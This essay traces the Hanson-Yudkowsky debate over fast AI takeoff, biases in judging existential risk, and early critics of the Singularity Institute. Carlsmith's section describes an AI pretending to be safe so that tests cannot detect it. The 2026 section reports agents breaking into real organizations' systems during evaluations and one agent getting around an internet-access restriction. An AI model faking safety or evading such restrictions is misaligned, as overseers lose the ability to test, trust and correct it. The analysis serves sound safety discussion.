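Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which tells investors that it has found a set of tools that are extremely good at improving one another. It says it will develop them in secret and then use them to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade anyone of this. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience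 of a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. A few years later he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

Engelbart had the right ideas decades early, but they didn't make his team especially productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued instead that Engelbart's inventions did little to speed up the next ones.

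Hanson also compared AI with the three events that he thought had greatly and lastingly sped up growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He judged the three increases in the growth rate to be of similar size and expected the next one to resemble them, though he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would break. The change he expected was still fast. Yudkowsky reported that Hanson expected the world economy to double in between a month and a year. A reader commenting on *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post by Hanson, quoted more modest figures from one of his papers. In that paper's model, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year without machine intelligence, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 percent a year with it, doubling about every 18 months.

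Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about whether one project would leave everyone else behind. Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. A leader gains more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less when rivals can copy its work or when it needs supplies from them. The first living things seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, but the first farmers and industrialists had a much smaller advantage. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected it to leak in future too. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several more, including recursion. He also pointed out that an AI that seized poorly defended computers could keep other AIs from using them.

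They also disagreed about what an AI would mostly consist of. Hanson thought highly of Cyc, a project to enter a vast store of common-sense knowledge by hand, and believed accumulated content mattered more than a new architecture. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon, because there was no real thinking in it for the hardware to speed up.

The guest contributor Carl Shulman wrote two posts on brain emulation, Hanson's own subject, including one about emulation and hard takeoff. Even if emulations came first, a takeoff would not necessarily be gradual.

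### What counted as evidence

Hanson distrusted Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization because hardly anyone else had used them. By contrast, thousands of researchers had spent decades applying the concepts of growth economics to real cases and finding out where they failed. To test Yudkowsky's theory in a similar way, Hanson reasoned that if changes to the process of optimization matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with them. He looked at five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first multicellular animals 0.6 billion years ago. None of them fit the changes Yudkowsky ranked as most important, and at most two fit those he ranked second. In human history, writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few early farmers could write, so writing can hardly have caused farming.

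Yudkowsky replied that it hadn't occurred to him to derive predictions like these and that population and output were poor measures of what he meant. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better. If the number of rabbits is limited, wolves could become better designed but less numerous. He had wanted to know how quickly evolution finds new designs, which can't be observed directly in fossils.

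The wolf example is a good answer to anyone who equates progress with population. But when Hanson asked what data Yudkowsky could connect his ideas to, if not the historical record, Yudkowsky gave a much weaker answer, that broad yes-or-no predictions need less support than precise ones. That is true in general, but "AI will go FOOM" is a very large claim to make without a test. Hanson argued better in this exchange, though three accelerations in human history are also little evidence for predicting a fourth.

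### The dispute restated as a rate of return

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Hanson returned to the debate in *Foom Debate, Again*, where he summarized Yudkowsky's view as the claim that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement could become powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. He still thought it right to compare this scenario with earlier increases in growth, since it would be a sudden, large and lasting increase in how fast the whole economy's abilities grow.

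In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to put the disagreement in terms an economist could use. He asked how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it spends its thinking on getting more computing power, faster processors or better algorithms, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He described three possible answers, borrowing $k$, the neutron multiplication factor, from the reactor.

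| Return | Yudkowsky's name for it | What he thought would follow |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ below 1 | Fizzle | Self-improvement runs out, and AI doesn't replace most skilled thinkers |
| $k$ slightly above 1 | Combustion | The whole economy speeds up gradually as AI does more of its work |
| $k$ far above 1, with short cycles | Explosion | One AI rapidly redesigns itself and soon has technology of its own |

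The middle row is roughly Hanson's position, though Yudkowsky noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. The first row is based on the argument that many problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step forward. Suppose an AI that does 1,000 units of work gets back the base-2 logarithm of that, about 9.97 units. If it reinvests them, the return rises to 9.98 and then barely increases.

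A chess program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing power to improve steadily, whereas people seem to improve steadily with steady study. Yudkowsky thought this was because people learn general patterns in the game instead of checking positions one at a time. An AI's returns might therefore change as it learned better ways to think.

The paper proposed stating each side's curve of returns precisely enough that historical evidence could rule some of them out. This raises a better question than the one the two men began with, because it can have an intermediate answer and separates the size of the return from the time it takes. It also moves the argument closer to economics, Hanson's field. But nobody can measure the return for a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet, so in 2013 the choice between curves still depended on analogies.

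### What deep learning did to both forecasts

The AI that followed doesn't closely match what either man described. Both wrote about "hand-coded" AI, meaning a program whose workings people would design, whereas today's leading systems are neural networks that learn nearly everything they can do from data.

Several features of current AI systems favor Hanson. They come from companies that spend billions of dollars on chips and employ large staffs, and nobody has built one in a basement. Rivals tend to match a new ability within months, partly because researchers change jobs and publish their work, and partly because anyone can study a product once it is on sale. Much of the improvement has come from more data, more computing power and many small refinements. Much of the systems' knowledge also comes from centuries of human writing, a far larger store of accumulated content than Cyc ever had.

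Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how general the systems would be. A single network can write software, translate a contract and explain a joke, and its makers didn't build a separate component for each. Entering facts by hand proved a poor way to give a machine common sense. AI has come much further than brain emulation, which Hanson expected to arrive first. A few simple ideas about learning did more than Hanson seems to have expected, though they needed enormous resources to work well.

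One of the best forecasts in the debate came from a reader, luzr, in a comment on *Hard Takeoff*. He suspected that a working AI's code would be short and already well optimized, and that the mind itself would be a vast collection of learned numbers and connections. Rewriting the code would then gain little, and the AI might understand its own network no better than people understand their brains. He added that an AI would have to test its ideas in the world, since it couldn't work everything out by thinking in isolation.

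This describes a language model quite well. It can't read through its billions of learned numbers and fix the faulty ones. It can help to write training software, suggest experiments and produce data for its successor, but the successor still needs weeks or months of training. For now these delays slow the loop, as the late neutrons slowed Fermi's pile, but they don't show that the return is below 1.

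### AI that speeds up AI research

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends partly on the definition. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term for everything from research in which people still do almost all the work to research in which AI does most of it. By that definition, it has begun. Willison (2026) describes *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's account of how its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with some independence. He thinks such work took off there in 2026, as it did nearly everywhere else. Yudkowsky meant something much narrower in 2008, an AI that rewrites the machinery of its own thinking.

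Anthropic tried to measure the change in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those percentages. The company reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

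A simple calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest as fast as before. If the project needs every part of the work, its speed increases by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

With $f$ at 0.26, that is a factor of about 1.35. AI has to do half the work to double the speed, and nine tenths to raise it tenfold. Anthropic's 26 percent isn't exactly a share of working time, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it explains why AI could do a large and growing part of the research for some time with little effect on the pace, and why the effect could then increase quickly as AI took over the last human tasks. Experiments may delay that increase further, because an AI that thinks of ten times as many ideas still needs computers to test them on.

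Faster AI development alone wouldn't show that Yudkowsky was right. Suppose a company needs twelve months to produce each new model, and AI assistance cuts this to nine. If the wait then stays at nine months, the speedup has happened only once, and people still have nine months to examine each model before the next one arrives. In a runaway, each model would shorten the wait for its successor. If the first wait were twelve months and each later wait were three quarters as long as the one before, the fifth would be under four months, and the waits would total less than four years, however many models there were.

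## One chance, and human reasoning said to be too poor to take it

A slow rise in AI capability would give people more time to find and repair mistakes, but it wouldn't make every mistake repairable. If AI ever becomes able to defeat humanity, there will be a first time that people run such a system, however long it took to build. The last of the seven premises is that they must succeed that first time and that they reason too badly to be relied on to do so. Someone could accept that a failure would be permanent and still expect people to avoid one, so the two claims need separate evidence.

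### Mistakes with no survivors to learn from them

People have learned to live with epidemics, car crashes and chemical accidents largely through repeated experience. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that they can't learn about extinction this way. He defined an existential risk as one that could either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Guarding against such a risk takes foresight and a willingness to pay for precautions before anything has gone wrong. He doubted that existing institutions were suited to this, because they had developed in response to disasters that humanity survived. One of his examples was a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked.

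Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that people created, because some of those involved had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but he still considered it a risk at the time because people can act only on what they know. Physicists got that question right without a trial run. In 1954, however, the Castle Bravo test produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, because the designers had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, wrote that the designers "correctly solved the wrong equation". Calculation can replace trial and error only if the theory includes everything that matters, and nobody has a theory of AI nearly as complete as the nuclear physics of the 1940s.

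In an October 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky traced his early optimism to a feeling that some things are not allowed to happen. He asked readers to compare a world where God steps in when things get bad enough with one that runs only on mathematical rules. In the second world, nothing keeps problems within the abilities of those who face them, so a species can die out if a problem is too hard. By 2022 he was calling the decisive moment the "first critical try", the first time a system able to defeat humanity is running, when a failure of alignment could not be undone.

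The word "first" is a little misleading because, as Carlsmith pointed out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), each later move into a new kind of dangerous situation is another try, with no more room for failure than the first. If ten such steps each carried an independent 5 percent risk of losing control for good, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. But he also thought that one success would be evidence that the method works, and that the resulting safe AI could help with the next step. If each step carried half the risk of the one before, starting from 5 percent, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 90 percent.

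Some critics deny that any human error could be final. An essay published by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, argues that people aren't powerful enough to create something that could annihilate everyone, and aren't so weak that they couldn't recover from their errors. People have recovered from every disaster so far, but nobody would be here to discuss it if they hadn't. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* adds that humanity has no record of surviving the new threats it creates for itself. If a system able to defeat humanity is possible, such a defeat would be permanent almost by definition. People still dispute whether anyone will build such a system and how well humanity could prepare.

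### Four experiments on judgment

Yudkowsky thought that hardly anyone would choose to end the world, so "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake". His 2006 chapter mostly surveys psychologists' experiments on the mistakes people make. In 2007 he retold two of these experiments in blog posts, one on planning and one on how people respond to large numbers.

In the planning experiment, Roger Buehler and his colleagues asked psychology students near the end of a year-long thesis when they realistically expected to submit it, and when they would submit it if everything went as badly as possible. On average, the students expected to need about 33 days, or 48 at worst, but they took 55. In another study, the researchers asked students for dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure of finishing an academic project.

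| How sure the students were of finishing by the date | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% | 19% |
| 99% | 45% |

This result has held up well for large projects, though people often overestimate how long a short task will take. Yudkowsky's remedy was to ignore whatever is special about a project and ask how long similar ones have taken. Hanson used much the same method to argue against him a year later, when he compared AI with farming and industry.

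In the experiment on large numbers, researchers told three groups that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would pay to cover the ponds with nets. On average, people told that the nets would save 2,000 birds offered $80, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88.

This result has held up less well. The survey also gave the birds as a percentage of the population, which was tiny in all three versions, so some respondents may sensibly have treated them alike. In most later surveys of this kind, people will pay more to save more, but far less than in proportion. Yudkowsky also cites a more typical study, on chlorinated drinking water, in which the amount people would pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, when the stated risk of death rose 600-fold.

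The third experiment measured overconfidence. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to estimate quantities such as total American egg production by giving a range they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside about 20 of the 1,000 ranges, but it fell outside 426. Training helped, but after detailed feedback and an explanation of the problem, another group still missed 19 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent before. Experts were overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Their ranges should have been right half the time, but none contained the answer. By 1982 a review of 34 experiments on such judgments had found overconfidence to be the overwhelming result. Later researchers have confirmed this, although people give wider ranges when asked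 separately for a low and a high figure.

The last is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda to 88 undergraduates as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had demonstrated against nuclear power. Of these students, 89 percent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Other researchers have reproduced the result many times. The error is much less common when researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description, so part of the error comes from the wording.

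The wording can't fully explain the mistake, because people also make it when betting on dice. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Sixty-five percent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, even though the shorter sequence comes up whenever the longer one does.

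These findings are sounder than some others from the same period of psychology, and they suggest that people will misjudge unfamiliar dangers. Yudkowsky stressed that the mistakes aren't due to carelessness. Offering people money for accuracy often makes no difference, even when the sum is three months' salary, and he saw no reason why telling them that humanity was at stake would work better.

### Yudkowsky's own mistakes

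Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, used himself as a further example. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they were coherent, they would have been fatal. He had worked out why going ahead at full speed was the wisest course, and he claimed to have allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake. But he had never felt that such a mistake could happen, much as a teenager who knows that people die in car accidents may still not wear a seat belt. He wrote that he had failed to grasp that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and that even the most careful of the competing projects could still not be careful enough.

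The essay also describes a pressure that doesn't appear in the experiments. In AI circles, someone ready to write code had far more standing than someone who admitted not yet knowing how to build AI safely. Researchers who heard about Friendly AI often replied that if they slowed down, less careful projects would overtake them. Yudkowsky suspected that they could easily imagine a rival winning but struggled to imagine that they themselves might kill six billion people.

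Yudkowsky's account of his own past isn't strong evidence about other people, but it does show that a clever person can think about a danger for years and still get it badly wrong. But he found his mistake by thinking, before anyone had built anything. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader called Cormac asked how much these "gross past failures" had reduced Yudkowsky's confidence in his current beliefs. The rule Yudkowsky took from the episode, never to proceed without knowing that it is safe, guards against overconfidence in safety but not overconfidence in danger.

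### From biased people to a failing civilization

None of these experiments tested a civilization. Airline pilots are presumably as prone to overconfidence as other people, yet flying is very safe. Investigators study each crash and publish their findings, regulators make every airline fix the fault, and crews use checklists instead of relying on memory.

Independent checking is especially good at catching random errors. If each of three inspectors finds 70 percent of the faults in a design, and their oversights are independent, only 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7 percent, of the faults will get past all three. But a bias is an error that people tend to share. Suppose one fault in ten is of a kind no inspector would recognize, and each inspector still finds 70 percent of the total. About 11 percent will then get past all three, and hiring more inspectors can't bring that below 10 percent.

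The thesis students had a shared error of this kind. Averaging the predictions of a hundred of them would still give about 33 days when the truth was 55. A university office with records of earlier theses could have predicted 55 without wiser staff. Institutions often outperform the people in them because they keep such records, as aviation does for millions of flights. Nobody can keep records of previous attempts to run a system able to defeat humanity. The two halves of the premise are therefore stronger together, because a one-time event deprives institutions of their best remedy for bias.

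Nuclear engineering is a closer comparison, since even a few reactor accidents are too many and engineers have to rely more on calculation. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first major attempt to work out the probability of such accidents. According to Yudkowsky, it asked experts for their best guess before asking how far off they might be, a procedure that tends to produce ranges that are much too narrow. People start from the first number and don't move far enough away from it. (In another of the experiments he cites, a number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations.)

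A reactor can survive some errors in the experts' probabilities because engineers build in safety margins and surround it with a containment building. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted and the building held in most of the radioactivity. Engineers who expect to be wrong can therefore design for it. AI developers can do the same up to a point, by restricting what a system can reach and monitoring what it does. But an AI system, unlike a reactor, might look for a way around these safeguards.

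Groups can also do worse than individuals. Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. With three people in the room, somebody reported it only 38 percent of the time, and a person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10 percent of the time. Later studies have found the effect weakens or disappears when the danger is obvious. Yudkowsky thought the effect might help explain why so few people worked on extinction risks, since each person sees others staying calm and concludes that nothing is wrong. AI companies that watch one another for signs of alarm could make the same mistake, though a company that saw its own system attack someone would have a clearer sign of danger than smoke in a room.

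### The same biases in people who expect doom

Yudkowsky repeatedly warned readers against noticing biases only in their opponents. He cited experiments in which people who knew more about politics were more biased in judging arguments about gun control and affirmative action, because they were better at finding fault with arguments they disliked. He had himself once given a 90 percent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, but by 2006 he considered this forecast "complete gibberish".

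Critics have collected other examples. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that he made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later said that a second version would either defend its overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky more explicitly or leave it out. Past overconfidence is a good reason not to accept someone's estimate on trust, but it can't refute an argument that readers can check.

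The conjunction fallacy is more awkward for the case for doom, since a detailed argument can seem more convincing with every step added to it. If each of the seven premises had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, all seven would be true with a probability of

$$0.9^7\approx 0.48$$

Yudkowsky could answer that the premises are not independent and that some may be unnecessary. He also made the same complaint about reassuring arguments. Someone who says people needn't worry because of A, B, C, D and E may be relying on all five, and extinction could happen in many ways, including some nobody has thought of. This is a fair reply, but whether the case for doom is a single argument with many premises or several arguments with few premises each is a question about AI that psychology can't settle.

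The evidence on overconfidence is a reason to distrust both very high and very low probabilities. Yudkowsky suggested that when an expert says "a million to one" without accident statistics or a well-tested model, the odds are more like twenty to one. Nobody has statistics or a tested model for superintelligence, so anyone who is 99.9 percent sure that it would kill everyone, or that it wouldn't, should become less sure. Both would then give doom a probability high enough to justify expensive precautions, but lower than the near-certainty that Yudkowsky now defends.

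### Whether practice carries over

The main reply to the premise is that people can practice on weaker systems, and Legg made a version of it in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving the problem of Friendly AI completely before building a powerful AI. Legg thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete design to work on would probably miss important things, and would take so long that somebody else would get there first. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless it is somewhere good. Later events support Legg in one respect, because researchers can now study real systems that plan, cheat and write software. They have learned things from these systems that nobody predicted by thought alone, such as how broadly training a model to write bad code can change its behavior.

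Carlsmith has carefully examined what such practice can teach. He calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI in situations where it couldn't take control even if it tried. They then have to rely on it in situations where it could, which they can't test directly without running the risk they want to avoid.

People do sometimes rely on behavior they have never tested. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, but earlier Apollo missions had rehearsed nearly everything except the touchdown, and nothing the engineers were testing could deliberately mislead them. If the landing had failed, the astronauts would have died, but NASA could have tried again, as it did after a fire killed three other astronauts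 on the ground in 1967.

He lists five things that make the problem harder for AI:

- People may be unable to tell whether an AI has behaved well, for instance in a field they don't understand.
- Even when they can tell, they may not manage to get it to behave well.
- Some situations aren't available for testing, such as tasks that take many months or a world in which somebody has already cured cancer.
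- The AI may be working against the people who test it.
- Nobody fully understands what goes on inside it.

The third difficulty gets worse with time, because a more capable AI has dangerous options in more situations. An AI that can manipulate people may be unsafe even to talk to.

The fourth is the most serious, and Carlsmith thinks it is one of the main differences between AI and a technology such as nuclear reactors. A simple calculation shows how it can make practice worthless. Suppose that before testing, the probability that an AI is only pretending to be safe is $p$, that a pretender gives itself away in a fraction $s$ of tests, and that a sincere AI never fails one. After $n$ tests without a failure, the odds that it is pretending are

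$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-s)^n$$

If the odds start at even and a pretender slips on average once in 1,000 tests, then 3,000 clean tests reduce the probability of pretense from 50 percent to just under 5. If the pretender never slips, the probability stays at 50 percent, however many tests people run. People therefore learn most from practice with systems that aren't yet good at hiding what they would do.

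Carlsmith breaks the task into four steps. Developers must get the AI to follow instructions wherever they can safely test it, make sure it isn't faking, get it to follow instructions in dangerous situations too, and write instructions that rule out seizing power. He considers the second step the hardest and the fourth relatively easy. For the others, he puts a lot of hope in experiment. Researchers can test an AI in an enormous range of situations at computer speed, vary one detail at a time, and see how each change in training alters its behavior, which they could never do with a human. They can also examine its inner workings. He thinks it may not be that hard to get an AI of roughly human ability that can be trusted more than a person to turn down a chance to take over the world. He recognizes that this is a modest standard and doesn't claim to have a solution.

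He also thinks the task is narrower than it sounds, because an AI has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that even an AI with alien motivations could follow instructions safely where it matters. If so, developers could succeed on the first critical try without giving the AI human values.

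They might still not prepare adequately, because success with small dangers can make people careless about large ones. Yudkowsky cites research on dams and levees, which make floods less frequent and so lead people to take fewer precautions. The floods that still happen then do so much more damage that average yearly losses rise. A company whose weaker models have never caused serious harm could be falsely reassured in the same way.

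### Incidents and pauses in 2026

By 2026 companies could no longer take comfort in a clean record. That July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of several real organizations during misconfigured security evaluations, the earliest in April. People let this happen by setting up tests wrongly, not through any subtle flaw in their reasoning.

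Those who doubt that people can get a first critical try right have a strong case here. These were among the best-funded AI companies, they were testing for this kind of danger, and they failed at something much simpler than aligning a superintelligence. One round of corrections was not enough either. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, but in September an agent in another training run got around a restriction on its internet access.

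But the companies also did several things that were unexpected given Yudkowsky's account of AI researchers in 2008. They published what had gone wrong. Anthropic suspended some of its evaluations and its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI stopped much of the work on its most capable models after the September incident. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model that hadn't reliably kept within its authorized limits in internal tests. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside the companies and for coordination on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. People still worried that a rival would get there first, but this no longer stopped them from saying that they weren't ready.

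All of this happened with systems that people could still switch off, so it was the kind of practice Legg and Carlsmith have in mind. It was useful partly because investigators could find out about the models' misbehavior. If the companies are learning from such incidents, the incidents should become rarer even as the models become more capable, but a few months is too short to tell.

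## Critics of the Singularity Institute's case, 2008 to 2012

Legg's complaint that people can't make AI safe without real systems to practice on was one of many the Singularity Institute received while the essays were new. Hibbard and Hanson had each attacked one part of the argument. Between 2010 and 2012, several people attacked the whole argument, including some who had been close to the institute. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI called OpenCog, had held the title of director of research there, and the institute had helped fund his project. Alexander Kruel, a German blogger, was a donor. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked into the institute because people kept asking GiveWell about it.

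### An argument that outsiders had to assemble themselves

Goertzel published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)" in October 2010, and IEET also carried it. The Scary Idea was that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel accepted that AI could do this, but he couldn't find an argument that it was likely, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. So he put one together from four claims. The first three were Yudkowsky's points about the space of possible minds, the complexity and fragility of human values, and fast self-improvement. The fourth was that a fast takeoff will probably end badly unless the AI was provably Friendly from the start. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from these premises, but he found the first reasonably plausible and doubted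 the other three.

Two months earlier, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (Kruel, 2010) had made a similar complaint. (SIAI was short for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the institute's full name at the time.) Kruel could follow many of the individual arguments but couldn't tell how far to trust them together. The estimates seemed to support one another without resting on any data, and he called the result a "castle in the air". No outsider had reviewed it, yet people were giving the institute considerable amounts of money.

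Yudkowsky first asked whether Kruel had read the essays. He said the positive arguments were simple and only the refutations of bad counterarguments were long. The case for expecting unfriendly AI, for instance, was that most possible artificial minds are unfriendly and most intuitive ways of building a friendly one fail. Another reader replied that an organization asking for money should expect to explain itself often and at several levels of detail. On 1 November Kruel followed up with a post called "What I would like the SIAI to publish".

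The critics were right about this. Yudkowsky's short version doesn't explain the two points they doubted: why a mind that engineers build on purpose should resemble one picked at random, and why the methods those engineers would actually use should fail. The essays contained answers, but readers had to find them and decide how they fitted together.

In 2011 Yudkowsky collected some of the essays' arguments in an academic paper, "Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures". The paper restated the case that human values are complex and fragile. It answered Goertzel's doubts about that claim but did much less to show that a fast takeoff was likely.

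The philosopher David Chalmers had by then written out a different part of the case. "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) argues that people will build AI of human ability, that such AI will lead to AI more capable than any human, and that this will lead to AI far beyond human ability. Each step assumes that nothing such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. Chalmers had come to the subject partly through the institute's conference, but he stated the argument in his own terms and considered objections to each premise. He treated the machine's values as a further question. A superintelligence could want almost anything if reason places no limits on what a mind can want, but it might turn out well if reason favors morality. The paper therefore gave academics an argument for superintelligence that they could check, but it did not argue that superintelligence would lead to doom.

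Yudkowsky eventually presented numbered premises to a skeptic, the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2016) agreed with part of the first, that AIs are not automatically nice. He couldn't tell whether he agreed with the rest of that premise, on the "orthogonality thesis" and "consequentialist means-end reasoning", because it contained so much jargon.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, called the institute's scenario "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". A conjunctive claim is one that requires several things to be true together. Suppose that disaster requires six steps. People build a general AI, it becomes far more capable than they are, it acts on its own, it has a goal they didn't intend, pursuing that goal would kill them, and nobody stops it. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the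 chance of all six is

$$0.8^6\approx 0.26$$

Someone who finds every step likely should still think the disaster unlikely. But the result depends heavily on the figures. The probability of disaster rises to 74 percent if each step is given 95 percent, and falls below 5 percent if each is given 60.

The steps don't need to be independent for this calculation to be right, but each figure has to be the chance of that step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, which people easily forget. An ordinary AI might be easy to stop, for instance, but one that is already far more capable than its makers is not. Anyone who uses the figure for an ordinary AI will get too low a total. Dividing the story into more steps can also lower the total. If a skeptic splits one of the 80 percent steps into three and gives each part 80 percent, that step drops to 51 percent, although nothing about AI has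 changed.

Muehlhauser (2012), the institute's director, answered in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that the case depended on far fewer claims all being true than it seemed to. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people like, and that people can improve the odds and should start now. None of this requires an AI to improve itself suddenly. Sudden change could also come from what he called a computing overhang. If plenty of hardware is already available when somebody writes the software, people could go from one autonomous AI to ten billion as fast as they can copy files.

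Suppose there are three independent routes to disaster, each with the 26 percent chance above. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.74<sup>3</sup>, or about 60 percent. In practice the routes would share some steps. If all three require the first two, which together have a 64 percent chance, and each then requires four steps of its own, the total is

$$0.64\times\left[\,1-(1-0.8^4)^3\,\right]\approx 0.51$$

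However many routes someone adds, the total can never exceed 64 percent, because all of them depend on the same two steps. The right method is therefore to multiply the things that every route needs, and to combine the alternatives by working out the chance that all of them fail. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later used a formula of this kind for catastrophic risk from AI:

$$P_A\times\left[\,1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\,\right]\times(1-P_D)$$

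Here $P_B$ and $P_C$ are the alternatives, and the other two factors apply whichever of them occurs.

One respondent to Kruel's questions about extinction multiplied six factors and got 0.000045, less than 1 in 20,000. He added that this was only part of the risk, because his scenario was fairly narrow. Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse. A future in which AI stays under control because progress is slow, companies are careful and governments cooperate is also a conjunction, unless any one of the three would be enough.

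Muehlhauser's reply works better as an answer about the danger than as a reason to donate. However many routes lead to disaster, a donor still has to multiply by the probability that the institute's theory will be relevant when powerful AI arrives. Karnofsky thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He was half right. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so much of the theory the institute planned has had little application. But every company that trains a model now faces the practical question of whether the model's goals match its makers' intentions.

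Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument, and so did the institute's leaders, who claimed that the chance wasn't tiny. A commenter on a post by GiveWell (2010) had already suggested that a charity trying to prevent the end of life might bring it about. Anyone who gives weight to a tiny chance of enormous benefit has to weigh that risk too, even if it is just as small.

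### Minds raised among people

Goertzel thought the institute had the wrong kind of machine in mind. In his view, people grasp human values mostly through experience and empathy and can't state them precisely, so an AI should learn them by living among people. He proposed building artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, and studying their ethics as well as their abilities. Humanity would decide only after that whether to build something superhuman, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over everyone and keep dangerous technologies in check.

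He also doubted that a proof of safety was possible for any AI that could run on a real computer. Such an AI would have to be somewhat unpredictable, and a proof about it would depend on the current laws of physics, which scientists might revise. Yudkowsky regarded this as a caricature, because he had never thought that a proof would guarantee safety. He believed that an AI that rewrites itself many times needs some assurance that its goals will survive each rewrite, and that it might work with a proof of this but certainly wouldn't without one.

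In "Detached Lever Fallacy" (2008), Yudkowsky had answered the idea that a good upbringing would make an AI kind. He argued that kindness affects how human children turn out because evolution gave them brains that respond to it. A programmer who copies the upbringing without that machinery is like someone who breaks a lever off a control panel and expects it to work at home. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks affection alone would be enough, but Goertzel was proposing to experiment until he found out which machinery worked. The institute's main reason for forbidding that was the danger that an early system would suddenly take off.

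The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected to the assumption that an AI would have a single top-level goal. He expected a workable mind to be governed by a very large number of weak constraints acting at once. If a thousand equally weighted constraints govern an AI and five are faulty, the other 995 will usually outweigh them, so a single badly worded instruction could not lead the AI to turn the world into paperclips.

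The institute could cite Omohundro, who argued that a mind with conflicting preferences has a reason to make them consistent. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a dollar for each swap, and after three swaps it would have what it started with and three dollars less. But making preferences consistent doesn't reduce them to one. An AI could rank outcomes consistently and still care about a thousand things. Loosemore's protection, however, works only if the faults in the constraints are unrelated, and if the same training produced all thousand constraints, they could share a mistake.

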